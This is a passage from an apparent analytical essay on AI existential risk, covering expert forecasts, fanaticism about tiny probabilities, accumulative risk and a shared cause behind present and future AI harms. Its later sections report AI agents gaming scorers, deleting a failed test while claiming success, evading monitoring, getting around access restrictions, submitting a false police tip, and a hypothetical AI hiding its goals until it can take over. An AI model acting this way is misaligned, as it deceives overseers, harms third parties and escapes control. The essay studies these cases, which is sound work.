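The study by Saeri and colleagues also makes it harder to separate present problems from long-term ones. It covered 24 kinds of risk, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and the experts gave each more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that these numbers summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Combining them also requires knowing how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be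 85 percent, but if they all had a single common cause, it could be as low as 10 percent.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun argued that personal AI assistants would block attacks by hostile AI much as spam filters block junk mail, while Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Disputes about AI companions depended much more on values and on what counts as genuine human connection.

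This suggests that evidence could settle some of the dispute about existential risk. But even if the two camps agreed on the facts, they might set different priorities, because people who all want to avoid extinction can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to make it less likely.

A tenfold disagreement also matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose an international agreement would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. If the risk is 3 percent, the agreement saves 24 million lives in expectation, and if it is 0.3 percent, it saves 2.4 million. Either figure would justify great effort. But for a donor whose project is only slightly better than the alternatives, a tenfold error would reverse the decision.

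### A year of new evidence

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that none of the preconditions for an AI catastrophe had appeared: no system had sustained its own improvement, shown strategic awareness of its own, or become dangerously misaligned beyond correction. Progress was smooth, he wrote, and required ever more computing power and human effort. He divided AI risks into "observable" ones, such as job losses and bias, and "speculative" ones, such as misaligned superintelligence, and wanted governments to concentrate on the observable ones.

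His division is less clear than it looks. His table of observable risks lists job losses as "300M+ jobs at risk", which is a forecast. One of his graphs shows yearly gains on a popular test of knowledge shrinking from 16.1 points to 3.6 as research spending grew. But the test's maximum score is 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached it.

El Louadi also argued that sixty years without any sign of runaway self-improvement should make people more skeptical. How much more skeptical they should be depends on how early the signs would have appeared if the danger were real. Suppose someone started with a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. If a real danger would have had an 80 percent chance of producing clear signs by 2025, their absence lowers the probability to about 2 percent. If that chance was only 10 percent, because AI can't do much to improve itself until it is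 nearly as capable as its makers, the probability falls only to about 9 percent.

Less than a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The faster period began in October 2025, just before El Louadi finished his paper.

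The estimate depends on how METR analyzed the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. But METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, which weakens El Louadi's claim that developers were simply buying progress with more computing power.

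METR did not find the runaway self-improvement that El Louadi was looking for. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR said AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

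Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 analysis put transformative AI about thirty years away, works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that doubling overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, tripling research output with the same experiments takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimated that methods are improving two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labor, and then raised her estimate to about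 ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a productivity boost of about twelve times, which is consistent with the model. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and the model's assumptions are simple. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", which relies on one company's figures, leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

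None of this shows that the resulting systems would be hostile. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows either basis, so the company did not have to wait for certainty.

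Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that vastly superhuman AI will arrive within five years, a 20 percent chance that it would have harmful goals, and a 50 percent chance that people would then fail to stop it. Multiplied together, these give a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. If METR's assessment persuades them to double the chance of early arrival, the chance of catastrophe rises to 6 percent. If they also raise the chance of harmful goals to 30 percent, because they think faster progress leaves less time for safety research, it rises to 9 percent. METR measured the speed of research, so its estimate is direct evidence about when such AI might arrive, but only indirect evidence about whether the AI would have harmful goals or whether anyone could stop it.

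## Whether a small chance of an enormous loss should decide what we do

Someone who thinks AI has a 3 percent chance of killing everyone can be alarmed without holding an unusual moral theory. But Müller's premise (b) is that the case for favoring the long term requires "ethical fanaticism", in which an enormous but improbable outcome can outweigh a moderate and secure one. Whether he is right depends on how small the probabilities are and what people would give up to act on them.

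Suppose a donor can pay for only one of these actions:

| Action | What it does | Whose lives count | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves 1,000 people for certain | The 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | Lowers the probability of extinction by 10^-10 | 10^16 future people | 1,000,000 |
| C | Lowers the probability of extinction by 10^-6 | The 8 billion people now alive | 8,000 |

The case for B relies on Bostrom's estimate of future lives, while the case for C doesn't count future generations. Both will almost certainly save nobody, but B seems fanatical to many people who would at least consider C.

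This is partly because people already act on probabilities like C's. People wear seat belts on car journeys of a few hundred kilometers, where the risk of dying is roughly one in a million. One in ten billion is the risk of dying on a drive of about 40 meters.

A more important difference is that C's benefit has a limit. C can save at most 8 billion people, so it beats A only if it lowers the risk by more than one in 8 million. If C turns out to be ten times less effective than the donor thought, it saves 800 people in expectation, and she should switch to A. B would still save 100,000 in expectation after the same reduction, and its supporters can make up for any further reduction by counting more lives. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) discusses another of Bostrom's figures, 10^52 lives for a civilization of digital minds spread across the stars. If that figure has a 1 percent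 chance of being right, lowering the risk by 10^-30 saves 10^20 lives in expectation.

Fanaticism, in the strict sense, is roughly the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some prize so large that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the certain benefit (Wilkinson, 2022, *In Defense of Fanaticism*). A donor can therefore choose B without being a fanatic if there are even smaller probabilities that she would refuse to act on, whatever the prize, though it is hard to say how small a probability must be before she should refuse.

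### A chain of small trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9 percent chance of giving you 10 years. This seems an excellent trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years, with a probability 0.1 percent lower than before, and you accept again. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

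Each trade looked good, but together they were a disaster. Wilkinson uses the same kind of chain for saving strangers' lives. If each trade is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people is better than saving one person for certain. The same reasoning works for any starting benefit and any final probability, so it leads to fanaticism.

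Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that "better than" is transitive or refuse one of the trades. To refuse a trade is to hold that, at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity". The chain resembles the one that led from a death to headaches, where someone might stop by saying that losing a limb and having a headache are different sorts of harm. A natural stopping point is harder to find here because probabilities run smoothly from 1 to 0.

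Timidity also has odd results when the prize was already unlikely. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that 1 percent of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. That is clearly an improvement. She then offers 100,000, or 998 after a malfunction, and so on. After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves 10^1003 people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. A timid person may have to say that the original machine was at least as good, although its only advantage is a 10 percent chance of saving anyone instead of 9.9 percent.

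However, the chain does not show that the donor should choose B. The devil multiplies the prize by ten at every step. Starting from A, the donor would need about 23,000 similar trades to reach B's probability of one in ten billion, and by then the prize would be a number of lives with about 23,000 digits, while B's prize has 17. To get from A to B in the same number of steps, she would have to give up 0.1 percent of the probability each time for only 0.13 percent more lives. Someone slightly cautious about risk could refuse such trades, so even a fanatic could choose A over B.

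### Ways of resisting

One way to resist fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value, like the ceiling on how bad any number of headaches can be in total. Close enough to that ceiling, nothing the devil could offer is worth even a slight risk.

The main problem with a ceiling on value is that additional good hardly counts once you are near it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives you 10^10 years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10^80 years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10^10 years already brings you close enough to the ceiling, then on this view you should take the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

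A ceiling on the value of the whole world also makes today's choices depend on events that nobody can change. If billions of people flourished in a distant galaxy long ago, the world may already be near its ceiling, and ending poverty on Earth would add almost no value. To use Wilkinson's example of ancient Egypt, a donor might have to find out how well the Egyptians lived before she could choose a charity.

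He proves that views without a ceiling do not entirely escape this problem. If they reject fanaticism, some choices will depend on how uncertain the donor is about the distant past. She may even have to prefer a long shot while knowing that anything she learned about the ancient Indus Valley would make her stop preferring it. The proof applies only if her uncertainty follows a particular kind of probability distribution, with a substantial chance of extreme values, so it may not apply to what people really believe about ancient history.

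Another way to resist is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. This protects you from "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You can keep your wallet even if you can't be certain he is lying.

But what the rule implies depends on how people describe the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and ignoring all of them would make the ten years worthless. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the possible outcomes, except to break ties. The main drawback of this version is an abrupt change at the threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance of creating one if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second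 is just above it.

Accepting fanaticism also causes serious problems. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The gamble saves 2 people if the first heads comes on toss one, 4 if it comes on toss two, 8 on toss three, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, because half of 2 is 1, a quarter of 4 is 1, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is therefore infinite, although the actual number will be finite. Whatever the result, someone who maximizes expected lives saved would rather give up that result and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face similar gambles even if they reject expected value.

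Fanatics also tend to become obsessed with infinity, because they should prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could build a utopia. If those descendants are fanatics, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to searching for infinite value, even as they become increasingly certain that it does not exist.

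Wilkinson nevertheless accepts fanaticism, partly because he distrusts people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. These mistakes are a good reason not to dismiss C just because its probability is small, but they are less informative about a probability of 10^-100. Surgeons can count the patients they harm and correct anyone who ignores a 1 percent risk, but nobody has experience with probabilities of 10^-100 that could confirm or correct an intuition about them.

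Some positions fall in between. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most extreme versions of fanaticism and its opposite. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects at ordinary speeds but fails at the extremes. If the comparison is right, a donor can rely on expected value when she considers C and doubt it when the probability is 10^-30. The comparison doesn't settle whether B's probability is already too extreme.

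### The total risk and the difference one action makes

Most people who worry about an AI catastrophe do not think its probability is tiny. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave about 5 percent, which means an expected loss of 400 million people now alive. Government spending to reduce a risk of this size is like spending on flood defenses.

Critics can reply that no donor or researcher controls the total risk. Funding a project or spending a career on safety research may change the probability of catastrophe by one in a million or much less. Someone who gives up a guaranteed benefit for such a small change might be a fanatic, even if the total risk is 5 percent.

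Tarsney thinks this reply leaves out part of the choice. Humanity could survive or die out whether or not the donor gives, and her donation slightly raises its chance of survival, just as a vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. He thinks we should care about how things turn out, not about how much of the difference is due to us. In his view the choice is still just as uncomfortable, since people who dislike betting on tiny probabilities will probably also dislike paying for tiny changes in larger ones. But his point does weaken the usual ways of resisting fanaticism.

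A rule that ignores very small probabilities, for instance, would still count a very small change in the risk of extinction. If extinction has a probability of 5 percent and survival 95 percent, both are far above any sensible threshold, so the rule gives full weight to a shift of 10^-10 from one to the other. According to a summary, Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* also argues that the case for the far future holds even if people discount small probabilities.

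A ceiling on value may not help either. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, no future can have a value above 1, and a future with 10^16 lives has a value of 0.99. B raises the probability of that future by 10^-10, so it is worth about 10^-10. If humanity survives, A adds 1,000 lives to the 10^16. On average, 1,000 lives contribute about 10^-13, but these last 1,000 contribute less because each life adds less than the one before. If humanity soon dies out, the people A saved die with everyone else. So B is still worth at least 1,000 times as much as A, as it was without the ceiling.

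The donor could still choose A by applying the ceiling to the good she does herself. But then the value of rescuing someone would depend on how many people she had already rescued, and it is hard to see why that should matter to the person in danger.

### Voting and safety engineering

People often act on a tiny chance of affecting a large outcome, as when they vote. Suppose that one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a national election, and that the better government would make each of 50 million people $100 better off. The expected benefit of the vote is $500, which is a good reason to spend an hour voting. However, many people vote out of duty or loyalty, so their voting does not show that they accept this calculation.

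Safety engineering is a better comparison. Suppose a backup valve lowers a nuclear reactor's annual chance of a meltdown by one in a million, and a meltdown would kill 10,000 people. The valve saves a hundredth of a life per year in expectation. A regulator that values a life at $5 million should require the valve if it costs less than $50,000 a year. Few people would call that decision fanatical, even though the reactor will almost certainly never need the valve.

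Choosing C means letting 1,000 people die, and paying for the valve also means letting people die, because the money could have saved lives elsewhere. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of a young child for about every $3,710 it receives, so $50,000 could save 13 children. Like the donor who chooses C, the regulator gives up nearly certain rescues for a small chance of saving lives, but at a far worse rate. This may be a reason to criticize nuclear regulation, or it may show that a regulator has special duties to the people who live near a reactor. In either case, the small probability is not what makes the choice questionable.

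The valve and C differ more in the quality of the evidence. Engineers can test valves and study how often similar ones have failed. Nobody can observe a one-in-a-million change in the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a safety project might even increase the risk. If C has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, it saves only 1,600 people in expectation. If those chances are 55 and 45 percent, it saves 800, and A is better.

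Suppose many people acted in the same way and their effects added up. Then 10,000 projects like C would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point and save 80 million living people in expectation. The same number of projects like A would save 10 million people for certain. This is still a difficult choice for anyone who dislikes risk, but one percentage point is no longer a tiny change in probability. The same reduction would take 100 million projects like B. That many projects like A would save 100 billion people, more than twelve times the number now alive. So nobody could justify B as a contribution to protecting living people, and the case for it has to rest on future generations.

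At the GiveWell figure used earlier, saving 80 million people from malaria would cost about $300 billion, if there were that many people to save and the price never rose. If only living people count, a safety program is better value than bed nets when it can lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point for less than that. Whether any program can do so is a factual question, and people can answer it either way without being fanatics.

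Curran's limit on adding up tiny claims would rule out C as well as B. This objection is separate from the charge of fanaticism, so C's supporters have to answer it even if they are not fanatics.

### Does the case for the long term need premise (b)?

People who give priority to long-term AI risk do not need premise (b) if they believe the risk is at least a few percent and that governments, companies or large research programs can reduce it substantially. They can compare the lives at stake in the usual way, and they can change their minds if the risk or the reduction turns out to be small. A donor who chooses C can do the same. The premise applies to people who would put extinction first however little they could do about it, because the future might contain so many lives. Those who choose B without accepting this more general claim fall between these two groups, and they need to explain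 which probabilities are too small.

Müller's alternative, the "normal balance" of expected utility, does not rule out fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who ranks options by expected value must be a fanatic unless value has a ceiling, and even with a ceiling, B can have a higher expected value than A. Thorstad's argument about later centuries gives Müller a simpler reason to prefer A, since B saves only four people in expectation if the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent per century.

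## Whether present harms and future catastrophes can be separated

Long-term AI risks can differ in kind from present harms only if they are separate classes of problem. A donor choosing between saving 1,000 people now and lowering the risk of extinction makes a similar assumption, that no project does both. Some researchers doubt that the two classes are separate, either because small harms could build up into a catastrophe or because the same failure could cause both.

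People usually separate present harms from future catastrophes by how far the damage spreads and whether society can recover from it. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies biased AI, because he did not consider hers "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites Hinton as a typical example and objects that this division ignores how one kind of problem might lead to the other.

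### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived causes permanent collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

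In the decisive case, all the damage comes from a single machine that can reach everything. Each computer it takes over helps it take over more, and nothing counteracts this. In the accumulative case, many separate AI systems each damage a part of society. Trading programs might make markets unstable while recommendation systems make politics more hostile, and the damage spreads wherever markets and politics affect each other. Society partly recovers after each setback but becomes more fragile overall.

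Suppose a country's institutions suffer 10 units of new damage every year and collapse if the total reaches 80. If the country repairs half of the existing damage each year, the total never exceeds 20. If it repairs only a tenth, the total climbs toward 100 and passes 80 in the sixteenth year, even though the yearly damage never increased. With the faster repairs, a sudden shock of 50 would bring the total to 70 at most, and the country would recover. With the slower repairs, the same shock would cause collapse from the fourth year on.

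Both countries suffer the same harms each year and differ only in how quickly they repair the damage. A list of the harms AI has caused therefore can't show how close a society is to collapse.

### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

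In her version of 2040, AI manages much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies now watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

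The collapse then happens quickly:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilized, crash.
3. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order.
4. Small errors in AI systems become serious under the strain, and hospitals and communication networks begin to fail.
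5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. Civilization collapses, possibly for good.

The harms that accumulate in this scenario are each large. Losing 40 percent of jobs would be a disaster even if the power stayed on, and so would an epidemic from a homemade pathogen. Many of these harms also require much better AI than the system that helped select Dutch parents for investigation. In Kasirzadeh's version of 2040, AI systems maintain and improve themselves, which is why the new jobs people had expected never appeared. The scenario makes it plausible that several large future harms could be worse together than separately, but it is weaker evidence that today's AI harms could add up to the end of civilization.

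The last step is also doubtful. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing its recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The world economy recovered from COVID-19. A collapse might still be permanent if it ended in a dictatorship that no one could remove. Otherwise, the argument supports only a weaker view, which Kasirzadeh also offers, that accumulating harms could cause a catastrophe short of an existential one.

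She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one. Neither has happened, and she does not estimate the probability of either.

### Signs that harms are accumulating

Critics could say that the combined effects of so many small disruptions are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and requires monitoring systems to detect when damage is compounding and approaching a critical threshold. She leaves it to later research to find where the thresholds lie. Until they are known, people can interpret almost any bad news about AI as a sign that collapse is approaching.

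She cites work on early-warning signals that suggests a better test. Ecologists have found that some systems, such as lakes, recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the example of the two countries, the resilient one repairs half the damage from a shock within a year, while the fragile one needs almost seven years. Researchers could measure how long hospitals take to recover from cyberattacks, or markets from sudden crashes. If recovery times grew while the attacks and crashes stayed equally severe, that would be evidence that institutions were wearing down. Steady or falling recovery times would count against the accumulative hypothesis, even if the number of AI incidents was rising.

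Researchers would also need evidence that harms in one area make harms in another worse. For example, they could compare how well towns cope with power cuts after different amounts of exposure to fake news. And they would have to separate the effects of AI from other causes, because Americans' trust in their government fell sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, long before AI was widely used.

Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations of how AI's harms interact. These could show which connections between institutions matter most, but their predictions would depend on assumptions like the repair rates above. If a country repaired a fifth of its damage each year, the damage would level off at 50 units and the country would not collapse without a further shock, so even a modest error in the repair rate could reverse the prediction.

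### How present AI could increase other risks

AI could also contribute to an existential catastrophe with another direct cause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI can do this without reaching human-level intelligence. They borrow the term "existential risk factor" from Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be an existential risk itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves humanity less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push countries to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

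Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several routes from AI to such catastrophes, including rivalry between countries. If American and Chinese leaders each believe that the other side may win a race to develop AI, they may cooperate less, neglect safety and invest in autonomous weapons, all of which could make war between them more likely. This could happen even if both sides overestimate what AI can do, because believing they are in a race is enough to make them compete.

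Another route from present harms to future catastrophes is the power of technology companies over governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Governments that struggle to regulate companies over news may also struggle to stop them from taking shortcuts on safety. AI surveillance shifts power from citizens to the state and could make lock-in easier. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe routes through information security. For example, automated disinformation might persuade many people to refuse a vaccine during a severe pandemic.

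These routes are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate AI's net effect. They acknowledge that AI could also help people respond to existential risks, and deliberately say little about its benefits. If AI helps scientists design a vaccine months earlier, this might save more lives than are lost because of the disinformation.

Even a small contribution to a large risk can matter a lot. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that nuclear war will wipe out humanity this century, and that rivalry over AI raises this chance by a tenth, to 1.1 percent. The increase equals 8 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today.

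But this connection does not make the two moral problems the same. Suppose a government uses facial recognition to find and jail a journalist. Doing so violates her rights and may also make a permanent dictatorship slightly more likely. She can demand her release because of what the government has done to her, however little her arrest affects the long-term future. The act is wrong for two reasons, which could still differ in kind.

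### Why the two research fields need each other

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the divide between the two research communities a mistake. They think people who worry about the long term should pay attention to present issues because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. For example, a public agency that starts by testing hiring software for bias might later decide whether a powerful model is safe to release. They also think people who work on present issues could benefit from the other community's forecasting and contingency planning. A labor lawyer, for instance, might use a forecast of upcoming AI capabilities to draft protections before workers need them.

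These are good reasons for the two communities to cooperate, whether or not the problems are morally alike. Firefighters and burn surgeons, for example, can learn a lot from each other even though they do different work and have different duties to the people they help.

### The argument from a common cause

The claim that one failure causes both sorts of problem is more ambitious, because it would hold even if small harms never added up to a large one. The argument goes roughly like this:

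1. Developers can't spell out everything they want an AI system to do. They train it to score well on tasks and then give it instructions.
2. The scores and instructions never match what the developers want perfectly, so the system sometimes does things that nobody intended.
3. Today this usually causes small harms, because AI systems have limited abilities and limited access to the world.
4. The same mismatch could cause a catastrophe if the system were much more capable.
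5. So present harms and long-term risks are the same problem at different levels of capability.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that flawed training tasks contribute disproportionately to its models' misbehavior. Some of these tasks are easy to cheat on, and others are impossible to complete without cheating. A model that earns a high score by cheating learns to cheat again.

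Anthropic tested how far this could go by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, the model became willing to take potentially harmful actions to succeed and to tamper with the system that scored it. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is some of the best evidence that one cause can lead to both petty cheating and more serious misconduct, although the serious misconduct happened only in simulations. Anthropic does not think cheating during training is the only cause of such problems, and acknowledges that its models "are not perfectly aligned".

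Similar failures occur in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2 percent of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in a similar share it made serious attempts to evade monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then announced that it had updated all the tests. This might waste a programmer's afternoon or let a bug reach customers.

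### A false tip about a murder

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four types of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
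- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its own tool for fetching webpages

In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending tips. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page did not describe anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

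The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It rates them as significantly less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in describing its own incidents as minor, but the police account of the Philadelphia tip supports its description. Anthropic still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring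 would catch such behavior.

The false tip fits the first three steps of the common-cause argument well. Anthropic wanted harmless practice tasks, and any sensible employee would have understood that inventing evidence about a murder was not one. The case also belongs to both research fields. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have questioned an innocent person, which would have been a typical present harm caused by the sort of failure safety researchers study.

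However, the gap in the instructions was part of the problem, and a simple program that filled in every form it found might also have sent the police nonsense. Most of the other cases are closer to the loss-of-control scenario. Anthropic attributes them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The paperclip machine would also treat restrictions as obstacles. But getting around a fee to finish an assigned task is very different from an AI secretly pursuing its own goal and gathering enough power to achieve it.

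Incidents like these provide much less support for step 4. A more capable model might understand better what its developers want and misbehave less often. It might also be better at getting around restrictions and do more damage when it does misbehave. If unintended actions became 100 times rarer but each did 1,000 times as much damage, the expected damage would be ten times as high. We can learn how often systems fail today by counting minor incidents, but not how much damage a failure of a far more capable system would do.

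### What a shared cause doesn't settle

A shared cause would not make the harms morally alike, even if all five steps leading to it were right. In 1666, a fire that started in a London baker's shop destroyed about 13,000 houses. A baker whose spark only burned a hole in his floor might have been just as careless, but nobody would treat a damaged floor and a burned city as the same moral problem. After the fire, Parliament required new houses in the city to be made of brick or stone. The danger to the whole city justified this rule in a way that a few damaged floors would not have.

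Harms can also be morally alike when their causes have nothing in common. For someone who objects to extinction because it ends humanity, an asteroid that killed everyone would cause the same loss as a machine that did. Judging whether two harms differ in kind therefore requires looking at what happens to people and who is responsible, as well as at the technical failures involved.

A gradual transition between two things also does not make them the same. There is no exact moment when day becomes night, but noon is still different from midnight. Someone could arrange AI harms in a long series from a false tip to the end of humanity, with only a small difference between neighbors, and the two ends might still involve different principles. If humanity's survival is what matters, as Johann Frick argues, the series even has a fairly clear boundary, because humanity survives every harm except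 the last.

The common cause also explains only some of the present harms and some of the future ones, because many harms occur when AI does exactly what the people in charge of it want.

| | Limited harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what its operators want | A landlord orders software to reject applicants from poor neighborhoods | A dictator uses loyal AI to stay in power permanently |
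| AI does something nobody intended | Claude sends the police a false tip | A machine takes over and kills everyone |

The landlord's software is biased, but it follows his instructions, and making it do so more reliably would help him discriminate more consistently. It also isn't evident how the software could lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh herself notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Every injustice may weaken trust in institutions a little, but that is equally true when a landlord rejects the same applicants by hand, and few people would call his conduct an existential risk factor.

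Some catastrophes might not be preceded by smaller harms. If a machine conceals its goals until it is strong enough to win, as Häggström fears, it will have a reason to behave perfectly until then. It would not fill in false tips or delete tests, and its developers might take its good record as evidence that they had solved the problem.

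## Whether a difference would justify changing priorities

Someone could accept that long-term AI risk differs in kind from present harm and still have no reason to move any money. Several more things have to be true before the difference justifies a change in priorities:

1. The difference is a reason to spend more on long-term risk, and not only to forbid something, such as launching a machine that nobody has tested.
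2. Spending more would lower the risk.
3. The next dollar would do more good there than it would if it went to present harms.
4. Whoever is spending the money has no debt to pay first, such as the compensation that the Dutch state owes the parents.

The third step is necessary even though extinction would be far worse than a wrongful accusation, because the size of a problem alone does not determine where the next dollar should go. Heart disease kills far more people than snakebites do, yet a rural clinic with plenty of heart drugs and no antivenom should buy antivenom first.

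### Where the next dollar does most good

The marginal value of money or effort is the good the next unit does. It depends on how large a problem is, how tractable it is (how much difference effort makes) and how neglected it is (how little others are already doing). Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can choose the easiest and most useful tasks.

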